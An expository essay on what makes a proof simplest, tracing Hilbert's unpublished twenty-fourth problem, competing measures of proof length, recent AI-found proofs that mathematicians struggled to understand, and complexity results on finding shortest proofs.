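# Searching for the simplest proof: methods, limits, and whether shorter AI-found proofs are easier to understand

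## What is a simplest proof, and how is simplicity measured?

A theorem can have many proofs, which differ in length, in the ideas they use and in how easy they are to read. Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, has more than two hundred. Proof simplification is the attempt to turn one proof of a theorem into a better one, and "better" has usually meant "shorter". Mathematicians have long done this by hand, and programs now do it too. Programs also write a growing share of the proofs that need simplifying. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 721 machine-generated mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026.

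### Formal proofs and the programs that find them

Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose mixed with symbols, and they skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a fixed logical language. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules, so a program can check the whole proof. For example, Lean's textbook proves that "p and q" implies "q and p" by extracting p and q from the hypothesis and joining them in the other order. Even this small theorem takes several steps, which is why formal proofs of serious theorems grow long.

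Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a proof assistant, software in which people write and check formal proofs. Its users seldom write out elementary steps. They write tactics, commands that each carry out one or many logical steps, and Lean expands these into a complete proof, called a proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof term. *What is the kernel?*, a technical guide to Lean's checker, explains that a reader who trusts the kernel can ignore any bugs in the much larger software that searched for the proof. Many Lean proofs also draw on mathlib, a shared library written and reviewed largely by people. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, from 588 contributors. The kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, so it also accepts proofs that are needlessly complicated.

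An automated theorem prover, such as Otter, Prover9, E or Vampire, searches for a proof by applying fixed inference rules to a growing set of formulas. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (Kinyon, 2018) describes the output as a sequence of formulas, called clauses, each listed with the earlier clauses used to derive it. These provers work by contradiction. To show that x∗y = y∗x always holds, Prover9 assumes that it fails for two particular elements and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The prover reports the first proof it finds. Kinyon, an algebraist who has relied on such programs for nearly all his research since 2000, has never seen a first proof that was simple.

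A language-model prover, by contrast, is a neural network trained on a great deal of text that its developers have trained or prompted to write proofs in prose or in a formal language. Examples are GPT-f, DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof. It isn't restricted to valid steps by fixed rules, and it can write fluent prose proofs that are wrong, which is one reason developers have it write in Lean. Nikolaou observes that developers judge these systems almost entirely by pass rate, the share of problems they solve. This measure gives no extra credit for a short or readable proof.

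### Hilbert's cancelled problem

The question of what makes one proof simpler than another predates proof-search software. The German mathematician David Hilbert considered including it among the unsolved problems for his 1900 lecture in Paris. He presented ten problems in the lecture and twenty-three in the printed version, and mathematicians measured their progress against that list for much of the following century. The omitted twenty-fourth problem, on simplicity, stayed unknown until the historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in one of three notebooks, now in the university library at Göttingen, in which Hilbert had jotted down ideas from 1885 onward.

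The notebook entries are undated. Thiele (2003), in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*, dates this one to 1901 because entries a few pages later discuss two theses from that year. Accounts differ on when it was discovered. Thiele and Wos (2002), in an earlier article with the same title, say the mid-1990s, while Kahle and Oitavem (2018), in *What is Hilbert's 24th Problem?*, say 2000. Kinyon heard Thiele announce the discovery at a conference in Canada in the summer of 2000, so that may be the date of the announcement.

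Hilbert's entry is a single hasty paragraph that asks for criteria of simplicity, or a proof that certain proofs are the simplest possible, and for a general theory of the methods of proof in mathematics. Given two proofs of one theorem, he wanted mathematicians to keep working until they had derived each from the other, or had seen exactly which different assumptions and tools the two rely on. He also claimed, in Thiele's translation, that "under a given set of conditions there can be but one simplest proof." Later writers have often focused only on the search for the simplest proof, a reading that *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) criticises as rather narrow.

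Hilbert reasoned that every addition in a calculation applies some law of arithmetic, and that each application corresponds to a geometric theorem or a logical inference. He proposed counting these applications to decide which proof of a theorem, such as Pythagoras's, is simplest. Émile Lemoine had already done something similar for geometry in 1888, when he reduced all ruler-and-compass constructions to five basic operations and scored each construction by the number of operations it needed.

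Bodner (2025), in *Hilbert's problems, Kant, and decidability*, calls this conception of simplicity rather rudimentary. Operation counts are comparable only if every proof breaks down into the same small set of elementary operations, and Hilbert never showed that it does. Counting also can't determine which of two proofs is simpler when they use the same number of operations but differ in which operations they use or in what order.

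That second difficulty weakens the claim of uniqueness. Swapping two steps that do not depend on each other gives a new sequence with the same number of steps. Counting steps can therefore identify a single simplest proof only if such variants are treated as the same proof, and Hilbert gave no rule for treating them that way. Kahle and Oitavem expect most scholars to reject the unqualified claim, though they credit Hilbert with limiting it to given conditions, which in modern terms might mean a choice of axioms. They also distrust length as a measure of simplicity. Elisha Loomis collected more than 350 proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, Hilbert's own example, and they doubt that anyone would want to call the shortest of them the simplest.

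Nobody knows why Hilbert dropped the problem. Thiele suspects that proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs, was still too undeveloped in 1900 for him to state it well. Hilbert returned to it in a 1917 lecture in Zurich, where he listed a criterion of simplicity among the questions that any account of the foundations of logic must settle, but his students and collaborators did not pursue it. The closest work was Saunders MacLane's 1934 Göttingen dissertation on abbreviated proofs, which dealt only with brevity.

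### What there is to count

Formal proofs make Hilbert's counting easy to carry out. They also offer too many things to count.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Inference steps | Applications of an inference rule; the usual meaning of "length" for automated provers |
| Symbols | All the symbols in all the formulas of the proof |
| Level | Steps in the longest chain of inferences from a starting assumption to the conclusion |
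| Heaviest formula | Symbols in the largest single formula |
| Tokens | Names, numbers and signs in the source text |
| Tactics | Commands in a proof written for a proof assistant |
| Lines | Lines of source text |
| Checking time | How long a checker takes to verify the proof |

A proof's step count and symbol count can differ widely, since a proof with few steps may contain enormous formulas, as Pudlák (1998) points out in *The Lengths of Proofs*. Kinyon calls the size of a formula its weight, which is the number of symbols excluding parentheses. The associative law, (x∗y)∗z = x∗(y∗z), has weight 11. Pudlák also describes a measure closer to what an audience has to cope with, the size of the smallest blackboard on which a lecturer could present the proof if every formula has to stay up until its last use.

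For proofs in Lean, researchers more often measure the length of the text. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a project that trains language models to simplify Lean proofs, removes the theorem's statement and the comments and counts the remaining tokens. A name counts as one token however long it is, so citing a library theorem by name adds one token whether that theorem's own proof takes two lines or two thousand. *ImProver 2* (2026), a system with a similar purpose, counts tactics, and a single tactic can stand for many logical steps.

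Line count is an even cruder measure. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project working toward a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, had more than 994,000 lines when its developers assessed it, but over a tenth of them contributed nothing to either of the two large theorems at its centre. Checking time depends on which checker is used. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a second checker for Lean that runs between 20 and 50 per cent slower than the original.

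Even the number of inference steps in a proof depends on how reused lemmas are counted. Suppose a proof establishes a lemma, an intermediate statement, in ten steps and then uses it in three places. The lemma adds ten steps to the total if the proof is drawn as a graph, where the lemma appears once with an arrow to each place it is used, and thirty if the proof is drawn as a tree, where the lemma's full derivation is repeated at each place. *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) calls the graph count "compacted size".

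The gap between graph size and tree size is modest for small proofs. A worked example in *Generating Compressed Combinatory Proof Structures* (2022) has graph size 4 and tree size 7. But the gap grows quickly when lemmas rest on other lemmas. In a chain of n lemmas where each follows in one step from two uses of the lemma before it, the graph has n steps and the tree has 2ⁿ − 1, so ten lemmas give 10 and 1,023. The gap can also be large in real proofs. One by the logician Carew Meredith has graph size 31 and tree size 491, according to *Learning from Łukasiewicz and Meredith* (2021). For the theorem peano3 in the main library of Metamath, another system for formal proofs, *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a graph size of 3,647 and a tree size of 2.53 × 10²².

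Both numbers are correct. The graph count suits a reader who learns a lemma once and remembers it, while the tree count is better for someone who has to work through the lemma again at every use. Hilbert already leaned toward the graph count in his note. His example of simplification was that knowing a syzygy, an algebraic relation among certain expressions, greatly simplifies the proof that an identity holds.

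Which of two proofs is simpler can depend on the measure, as an example from Kinyon shows. He had Prover9 rework one of its own proofs repeatedly, using each version to guide the next search. One version had 192 steps, a level of 33 and a heaviest clause of weight 41. A later version had 195 steps, but its level was 29 and no derived clause weighed more than 33. Kinyon does not say which is simpler, and writes that the answer in such cases depends on the context. Toward the end he had two proofs of the same length, 150 steps, but one had level 40 and the other level 29.

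A proof's reported length also depends on which steps the program counts. Prover9 leaves out certain rewriting steps, so one proof can look shorter than another because more of its steps go uncounted. Many mathematicians also prefer an argument that runs forward from the hypotheses to one that works back from a supposed contradiction, and none of the counts above reflects that preference. Kinyon compares the search for simpler proofs to an optimisation problem whose constraints balance the measures in some way, though someone still has to choose that balance.

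A different choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Nikolaou wrote five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes, all in the same small logical system, and measured them in several ways. Three are versions of Euclid's argument. If a finite list contained every prime, it would contain the smallest prime factor of the list's product plus 1. That prime would then divide both the product and the product plus 1, which is impossible. The fourth proof, due to Goldbach, uses a sequence of numbers no two of which share a prime factor. The fifth, due to Furstenberg, uses topology.

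| Proof | Tree size (nodes) | Facts it depends on, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid | 74 | 13 |
| Euclid, with a separate lemma | 94 | 13 |
| Euclid, with one step spelled out | 119 | 15 |
| Goldbach | 92 | 17 |
| Furstenberg | 101 | 23 |

A version of Euclid's proof is the least simple of the five by tree size, but Furstenberg's is the least simple by the number of facts it depends on.

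### What a reader may want from a proof

Proof length still matters, because long proofs are hard to find, write up, read and check, as Lipton (2020) notes in *Logical complexity of proofs*. *ImProver 2* justifies counting tactics by arguing that shorter proofs are often easier to read and maintain, but it acknowledges that its measures are proxies and do not establish what human maintainers prefer.

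However, "easier to read" can mean several things. A reader may want to see that each step follows from the earlier ones, to state the main idea and say briefly why the theorem is true, or to reuse the proof's lemma or method on another problem. A proof is intelligible when a trained reader can do all three. Length measures none of these directly, and the proofs about primes show that it can be a poor guide to each.

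The longest version of Euclid's argument differs from the shortest at one step. The short version cites the fact that a number on the list divides the product of the list, while the long version derives it by writing the product as that number times all the others. This adds 45 nodes, all of which a beginner stuck at that point needs. *Hilbert's Lost Problem* (Lipton and Regan, 2022) proposed a formula that divides the length of a proof by the length of the definition central to its statement. A commenter made the same complaint about this formula, writing that the standard proof that √2 is irrational has at least three places where a student might hesitate, and that a proof that settles every such doubt keeps getting longer.

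Length also doesn't show which proofs share a main idea. The three versions of Euclid's proof share one and range from 74 to 119 nodes, but the arguments of Goldbach and Furstenberg, at 92 and 101 nodes, fall inside that range. Thiele quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who held that what matters is "simplicity of ideas", which counting equations or symbols cannot measure. Kahle and Oitavem similarly argue that Hilbert was thinking more about mathematical concepts than about logical bookkeeping, and that a criterion of simplicity therefore has to take account of the concepts in a proof.

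Making part of a proof reusable can even lengthen it. Euclid's proof is 20 nodes longer when it includes a separate lemma stating that no finite set contains every prime, but other proofs can then cite that lemma. In Lean, other theorems cannot use a fact established inside a theorem's proof. *Lean Census* (2026), a statistical comparison of Lean libraries, therefore counts such inline claims separately from proof length. It also counts how many other results in a library refer to a given one. A search that minimised tree size would select the version of Euclid's proof without the lemma.

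## Which machine-found proofs have experts been unable to follow, and why?

Length explains only part of why mathematicians struggle to follow some machine-found proofs. Of those that have puzzled them most, one takes up 200 terabytes, but others would fit on a page. Readers also get stuck on steps taken for no apparent reason, on tools they don't know, and on text that gives them no guidance.

### Steps that look arbitrary

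William McCune, who wrote the provers Otter and Prover9, used a computer to show that a single equation can replace the usual list of axioms for a group, the algebraic structure that describes symmetry. The proof is thirty lines long, and the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh says that a reader cannot follow any two consecutive lines of it (cited in Gamburd, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026).

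Every one of those lines is valid, but they are hard to follow because the designers of automated theorem provers stopped requiring steps to be easy. Logicians traditionally kept each step of a deduction simple enough for a person to grasp at once. In the 1965 paper that gave provers one of their basic inference rules, John Robinson pointed out that a computer didn't need this limit. A typical step in Prover9 takes two equations, substitutes expressions for the variables in both until part of one matches a side of the other, and then replaces that part. The program tries a great many such substitutions, and the printed proof includes only those that led to the conclusion. No reasons are given for them, because the program picked them by general rules such as trying short formulas first.

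McCune's most famous result had the same weakness. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them allow sums to be reordered and regrouped. The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, where n means "not". Alfred Tarski, among others, failed to settle the question. In October 1996 another of McCune's provers, EQP, found a proof that the three equations are enough after searching for about eight days. The proof is short, but its formulas nest negations so deeply that a reader has to count brackets to check a step.

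In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a version that reorganised EQP's derivation into a conventional proof. Louis Kauffman later redrew the formulas with nested boxes instead of nested negation signs, which makes it easier to see which parts match. Both kept the substance of EQP's proof, so the obstacle they removed was its presentation. The overall plan came from Steve Winker, who had shown years earlier that finding two elements with a certain simple relation between them would be enough to prove the result. EQP showed that such a pair always exists. It is harder to say why EQP's particular expressions work.

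The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in 2024, produced many more derivations of this kind. Its volunteers listed 4,694 equations that a single operation might satisfy and worked out which of them imply which others, a total of about 22 million possible implications. One of the hardest to prove was that law 1689, x = (y∗x)∗((x∗z)∗z), forces all elements to be equal. This is not apparent from the equation, and the derivation is a long chain of substitutions.

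Readers of proofs like these have no reason to expect that a given substitution will lead anywhere, and cutting steps would not necessarily help. A thirty-line proof is already short, and a twenty-line version might pack more into each line.

### Too many cases to read

Other proofs are too long for anyone to read, even though each step is easy to follow. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their software split the problem into about a million cases, ran for two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

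The reasoning inside each case is elementary. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. This restricts the colours in other triples until two triples require opposite colours for the same number. A person could check any one of these deductions in moments. But the proof contains no explanation of why the colouring first fails at 7,825, and nobody has found one.

Mathematicians had already argued over this kind of proof in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They reduced the theorem to nearly two thousand configurations of regions and had a computer check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof. Haken was unconcerned, and told a congress in 1978 that the computer could have printed the whole thing, perhaps on 30,000 pages, but that nobody wanted to see it.

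Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects the dispute to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people must be able to take in a proof well enough to recognise and reproduce it, though it need not be short or easy. The four-colour proof failed this test because nobody could read through its cases in the ordinary way, although its strategy was devised by people and easy to state. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one configuration from their list, and that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. A reader can understand this strategy and leave the checking to a machine.

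Shortening the proof helped in this case. According to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, trust in the theorem grew gradually and became almost universal after mathematicians produced a simpler proof, which still relied on a computer. The 1990s version used the same strategy but cut the list to 633 configurations. That made the proof easier to check independently, though there are still too many configurations for most readers to work through by hand.

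### A manuscript with no reader in mind

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is short by comparison, at 166 pages, and patient people can read it from beginning to end, though few have enjoyed it.

The equations describe how a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction, flows. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f an outside force, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f and ∇·u = 0.

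One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The proof describes a fluid, driven by a smooth force, whose speed becomes infinite at one point, which mathematicians call blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and sent each other almost 5 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, producing 616,000 lines.

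Most mathematicians accept the result because the Lean code compiles, but they complain that they can't learn from the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said "the paper is not written for humans". He couldn't tell from it which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas connected to other problems. But he thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

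Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since produced such a rewrite in two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) appeared within weeks of the announcement, and *Part II* followed in November 2026. Their account makes it possible to outline the argument.

The proof begins with a vortex that shrinks toward a point and spins faster without limit. This flow almost satisfies the equations. One part of the error fades fast enough near the moment of blowup to count as part of the smooth outside force. The rest is large and sits in a ring-shaped region around the vortex's axis, where the flow behaves as if some transport of momentum were missing.

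Small, rapid oscillations, which Lei and Ren call pulses, supply the missing transport. A pulse's velocity alternates in direction, so it cancels out on average. But the equations contain a term that multiplies velocity by velocity, and the product of two oscillating quantities need not average to zero. A pulse can therefore carry momentum outward or inward while adding almost nothing to the average flow. The surrounding vortex amplifies each pulse before viscosity damps it, which keeps the pulse confined in space and time.

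The vortex also limits the directions in which pulses can carry momentum. These directions form a cone, and the pulses can cancel the error only if it lies inside the cone. Much of the proof's first half shapes the vortex so that the error always lies there. The pulses leave smaller errors, which repeated rounds of corrections reduce further. The final remaining error is smooth and becomes part of the outside force.

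This outline explains the purpose of calculations that otherwise look unmotivated. A reader who doesn't know about the cone can't tell why the vortex needs such an elaborate shape. Unfamiliar tools caused less of the specialists' trouble than one might expect with a machine's proof. Lei and Ren trace the main ingredients to earlier work. For years, mathematicians had used a technique called convex integration, in which oscillations produce a chosen average stress, and others had studied how short waves grow and turn in a moving fluid. The broader plan of forcing a fluid to blow up owed much to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who worked without AI.

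A related case shows more clearly that bad writing can obscure ideas simple enough to explain aloud to another expert. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Yet Tao recorded, as Gamburd notes, that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of their work to him in a half-hour telephone call.

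Gamburd judged the OpenAI proof more harshly, noting shortly after the announcement that nobody had publicly said they had read all of it. He warned that machines would soon produce proofs too alien for anyone to understand in a lifetime. But he considered this proof unread rather than unreadable, and Lei and Ren's papers support that view.

### Are machines worse than people?

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint statement, which Tao posted on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They wrote that when someone solves a famous problem, other mathematicians usually study, discuss and simplify the new methods until, ideally, a textbook can present the result to students. They objected that AI companies often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly or isolating the new ideas, and then depend on willing mathematicians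 to do the rest.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) describes typical AI solutions as "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated" and full of unnecessary complications, though he grants that they may contain important new ideas. He writes that human work often passes through a similar stage, but its authors try not to leave it there. He also blames the way mathematicians reward work, since someone who polishes a discovery gets less credit than the person who made it, even if the polisher understands it better.

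The statement's critics pointed out that human mathematics can be just as hard to take in. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, cites the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He argues that interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians, and that this need not be a flaw. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had told Live Science that some papers have twenty authors, each of whom understands one part, and nobody understands the whole.

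These comparisons answer the objection that AI proofs are too large for one person to understand, but they don't fully answer Cohn's complaint. In Buzzard's example, somebody understood each part before the paper appeared, and a puzzled reader could ask that author for help. Nobody had understood the parts of the Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI released it. A famous problem will attract people willing to work through its proof afterwards, but it's less clear who will do this for the hundreds of manuscripts OpenAI released together in October.

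Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign the letter for a different reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he rejects the suggestion that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding to help them solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and that neither attitude is wrong. A proof that nobody can follow still has value for a mathematician who mainly wants the answer.

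One of OpenAI's October results settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which asks which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same sort. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result had removed several technical complications from his own research. He was glad to have the problem solved but did not know whether anyone understood the proof. Kim could cite the theorem without understanding why it was true, but he could not take a method from its proof and apply it to something else, as an intelligible proof allows. In the same report, Alpöge, who obtained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November, said that answers now often come before explanations.

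### A short answer that still needed explaining

In July 2026 the AI model Fable helped to find an answer to the Jacobian conjecture that is easy to check but almost impossible to guess. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point in space to another by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map can undo the original map everywhere.

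The counterexample is a map in three variables:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can verify this with pen and paper. For the second point, xy is −3/2 and the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Alpöge announced the map on 20 July, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a check in the proof assistant Isabelle dated the same day.

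Readers could follow every step but did not understand why the map worked. Tao tried to explain it to himself in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He began by showing how unlikely the map looks. Its three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all vanish, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a blind search would have had almost no chance of finding the map.

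Tao's explanation, which builds on a more geometric one that others had already found, starts by multiplying a linear polynomial, az + bw, by a quadratic one, cz² + dzw + ew², to get a cubic. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors, and any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial. Such a cubic therefore comes from three possible pairs, even counting pairs that differ only by a change of scale as the same. As a result, the map from pairs to cubics can't be undone globally.

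It can still be undone locally if the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root. A small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so one can tell which root belonged to the linear polynomial. Tao guarantees that they share no root by requiring their resultant to equal 1. The resultant is an expression in the coefficients that is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root. Requiring it to equal 1 also fixes the scale.

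The pairs have five coefficients, and the resultant condition reduces the dimension to four. The counterexample needs three, so Tao also requires the coefficient of z²w in the cubic to be 1. The remaining pairs form a three-dimensional shape inside five-dimensional space, defined by two complicated-looking equations. Tao finds polynomial coordinates that identify this shape with ordinary three-dimensional space, though there is no obvious reason why such coordinates should exist. Writing the multiplication map in those coordinates gives the AI's formula, up to trivial changes of variable.

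After reading this, a mathematician can explain that the counterexample multiplies polynomials and isn't invertible because the linear factor can have any of the cubic's three roots. Tao verified by calculation that his choice of coefficient flattens the shape, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen separately use a few simple properties to explain which products of x, y and z appear in the formula, but they leave the coefficients of those products as an open question.

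The original counterexample was very short. Tao's account is many times longer, and the added material gives the motivation that the formula lacked.

### What a shorter proof could remove

The most direct evidence that simplifying an AI's proof can help comes from work on fluid moving through porous material, such as water through sand. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to adapt a blowup proof by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Claude's first version stayed close to the original's structure, and Alpöge et al. judged it overly complicated. They simplified it by adding many ideas of their own, some from convex integration. A program that only deleted redundant steps could have removed some of the clutter but would have kept the structure that made the proof complicated.

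Lei and Ren also made cuts. The OpenAI proof recomputes the pressure several times within each round of corrections, whereas theirs does so once, after they have finished adjusting the velocity. Their version is still longer. The tables of contents for its two parts run to pages 179 and 102, so it has at least 281 pages, compared with 166 for the original. They wrote out calculations in full, explained how the pieces depend on one another and introduced a simpler model of the vortex's core. Both are specialists who set out to make the proof readable, and they evidently thought it needed more pages. They call the result "readable and accessible", but nobody has tested that on other readers.

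A proof may also be hard to follow because it uses tools the reader doesn't know. At the step where Tao had to show that nothing goes wrong as one coefficient approaches zero, the standard approach uses modern algebraic geometry. Tao, whose background is in analysis, instead estimated how large each error term could be and worked through the algebra by hand. An algebraic geometer might prefer a shorter proof that cites the general theory, but an analyst who doesn't know that theory would find it harder to follow.

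## Can a computer establish that a proof is the shortest?

A computer can in principle determine whether a given proof is the shortest, if length means the number of symbols. A formal language has a finite alphabet, so only finitely many texts are shorter than the given proof. A checker can test them all, and if none proves the theorem, the original proof is the shortest.

This search always ends, but rarely soon enough to be useful. There are about 10⁵³ sequences of ten mathlib theorem names, and a serious Lean proof is much longer than ten names.

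### Starting from the statement alone

A program given only a statement has no general way to calculate how far to search for a proof. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", there is no computable function b such that every provable statement of n symbols has a proof of at most b(n) symbols.

To see why, suppose b did exist. A program could take any statement F, count its symbols, compute b(n) and check every text up to that length. F would be provable exactly when one of those texts was a proof of it, because a provable F would have a proof within the bound. The program could therefore decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so b cannot exist.

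Only finitely many texts have N symbols or fewer, so a theory with infinitely many theorems has infinitely many whose shortest proofs are longer than N, as *Long and short proofs* notes. The argument about b gives a stronger result. For every computable function of a statement's length, infinitely many theorems have shortest proofs longer than the function's value. If only finitely many theorems exceeded some computable bound, a program could store their proof lengths in a table and would have a working b after all.

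Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, describes how to write short statements with very long proofs. One example is the statement that no proof of n symbols or fewer in a standard theory of arithmetic reaches a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that, if the theory is consistent, every proof of this statement within the theory has more than n^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed positive number. The statement can still fit on one line, because a huge n can have a short description, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰.

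If length is counted in lines instead of symbols, a program can't check every proof up to a given length, because a line can be arbitrarily long and so infinitely many proofs have ten lines. Buss (1989) proved in *The Undecidability of k-Provability* that no program can decide in general whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines in Gentzen's sequent calculus, a standard proof system. Such a proof has only finitely many possible outlines, each specifying which rule produces each line and from which earlier lines. But the program must also find expressions to fill in the outline, and Buss showed that this can amount to solving an arbitrary polynomial equation in whole numbers, which no program can do in general.

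### Gödel's letter

In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel imagined a machine that decides whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. He asked how many steps the best possible machine would need in the worst case (Gödel, 1956). Trying every candidate text takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Gödel thought it entirely possible that a number of steps proportional to n or n² would be enough.

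He saw that mathematicians could then choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Machines could replace their mental work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. His optimism came partly from other problems where a clever method had made trial and error unnecessary. One of his examples was using quadratic reciprocity to find out whether a number leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by a given prime.

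The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

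Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, provided that the input gives k in unary, as a row of k strokes. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof of k symbols quickly relative to the length of the input. If k were written in decimal, 1,000,000 would take only seven digits, and checking a million-symbol proof would take too long relative to the input to count as fast.

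To see why the problem is as hard as any in NP, start from satisfiability, or SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables x₁, …, xₙ makes a given formula φ true. Now consider the statement:

If T(a) and not T(b), then there exist x₁, …, xₙ for which φ(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ)) holds.

If a suitable choice exists, the statement has a short proof, which substitutes a for each variable that should be true and b for each that should be false, and then evaluates φ. Otherwise, the statement isn't a truth of logic and has no proof. A fast test for short proofs would therefore solve SAT.

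Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the problem is still NP-complete in propositional logic, which has no "for all" or "there exists". He also proved a claim that Gödel had stated without proof, that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n. Buss thinks Gödel was too optimistic about the rest. He argues that mathematics is inherently hard for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty lies in determining whether a proof of moderate length exists. His argument rests on experience, though, and AI systems have since found proofs that people had sought for decades.

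### Settling for nearly the shortest

Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues (2000), in *Minimum Propositional Proof Length Is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate*, showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always come within a factor of 2 of the shortest propositional proof, or within any other constant factor. The result also holds for a factor of 2 raised to the power (log n)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks toward zero. This factor grows faster than any power of log n.

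Their result covers nearly all the usual systems for propositional logic, whether one measures proof length in symbols or steps. It also holds if the program starts from a proof and only has to shorten it, as when simplifying a machine's output. Having a proof guarantees that an exhaustive search will end, but it doesn't make the search fast.

The argument is easiest to follow for resolution, a system that works with clauses, which are "or" statements such as "x or not y". Its one rule combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". A resolution refutation shows that a set of clauses is contradictory by deriving the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. For example, the clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x" are contradictory because the first two give "x", which combines with "not x" to give the empty clause.

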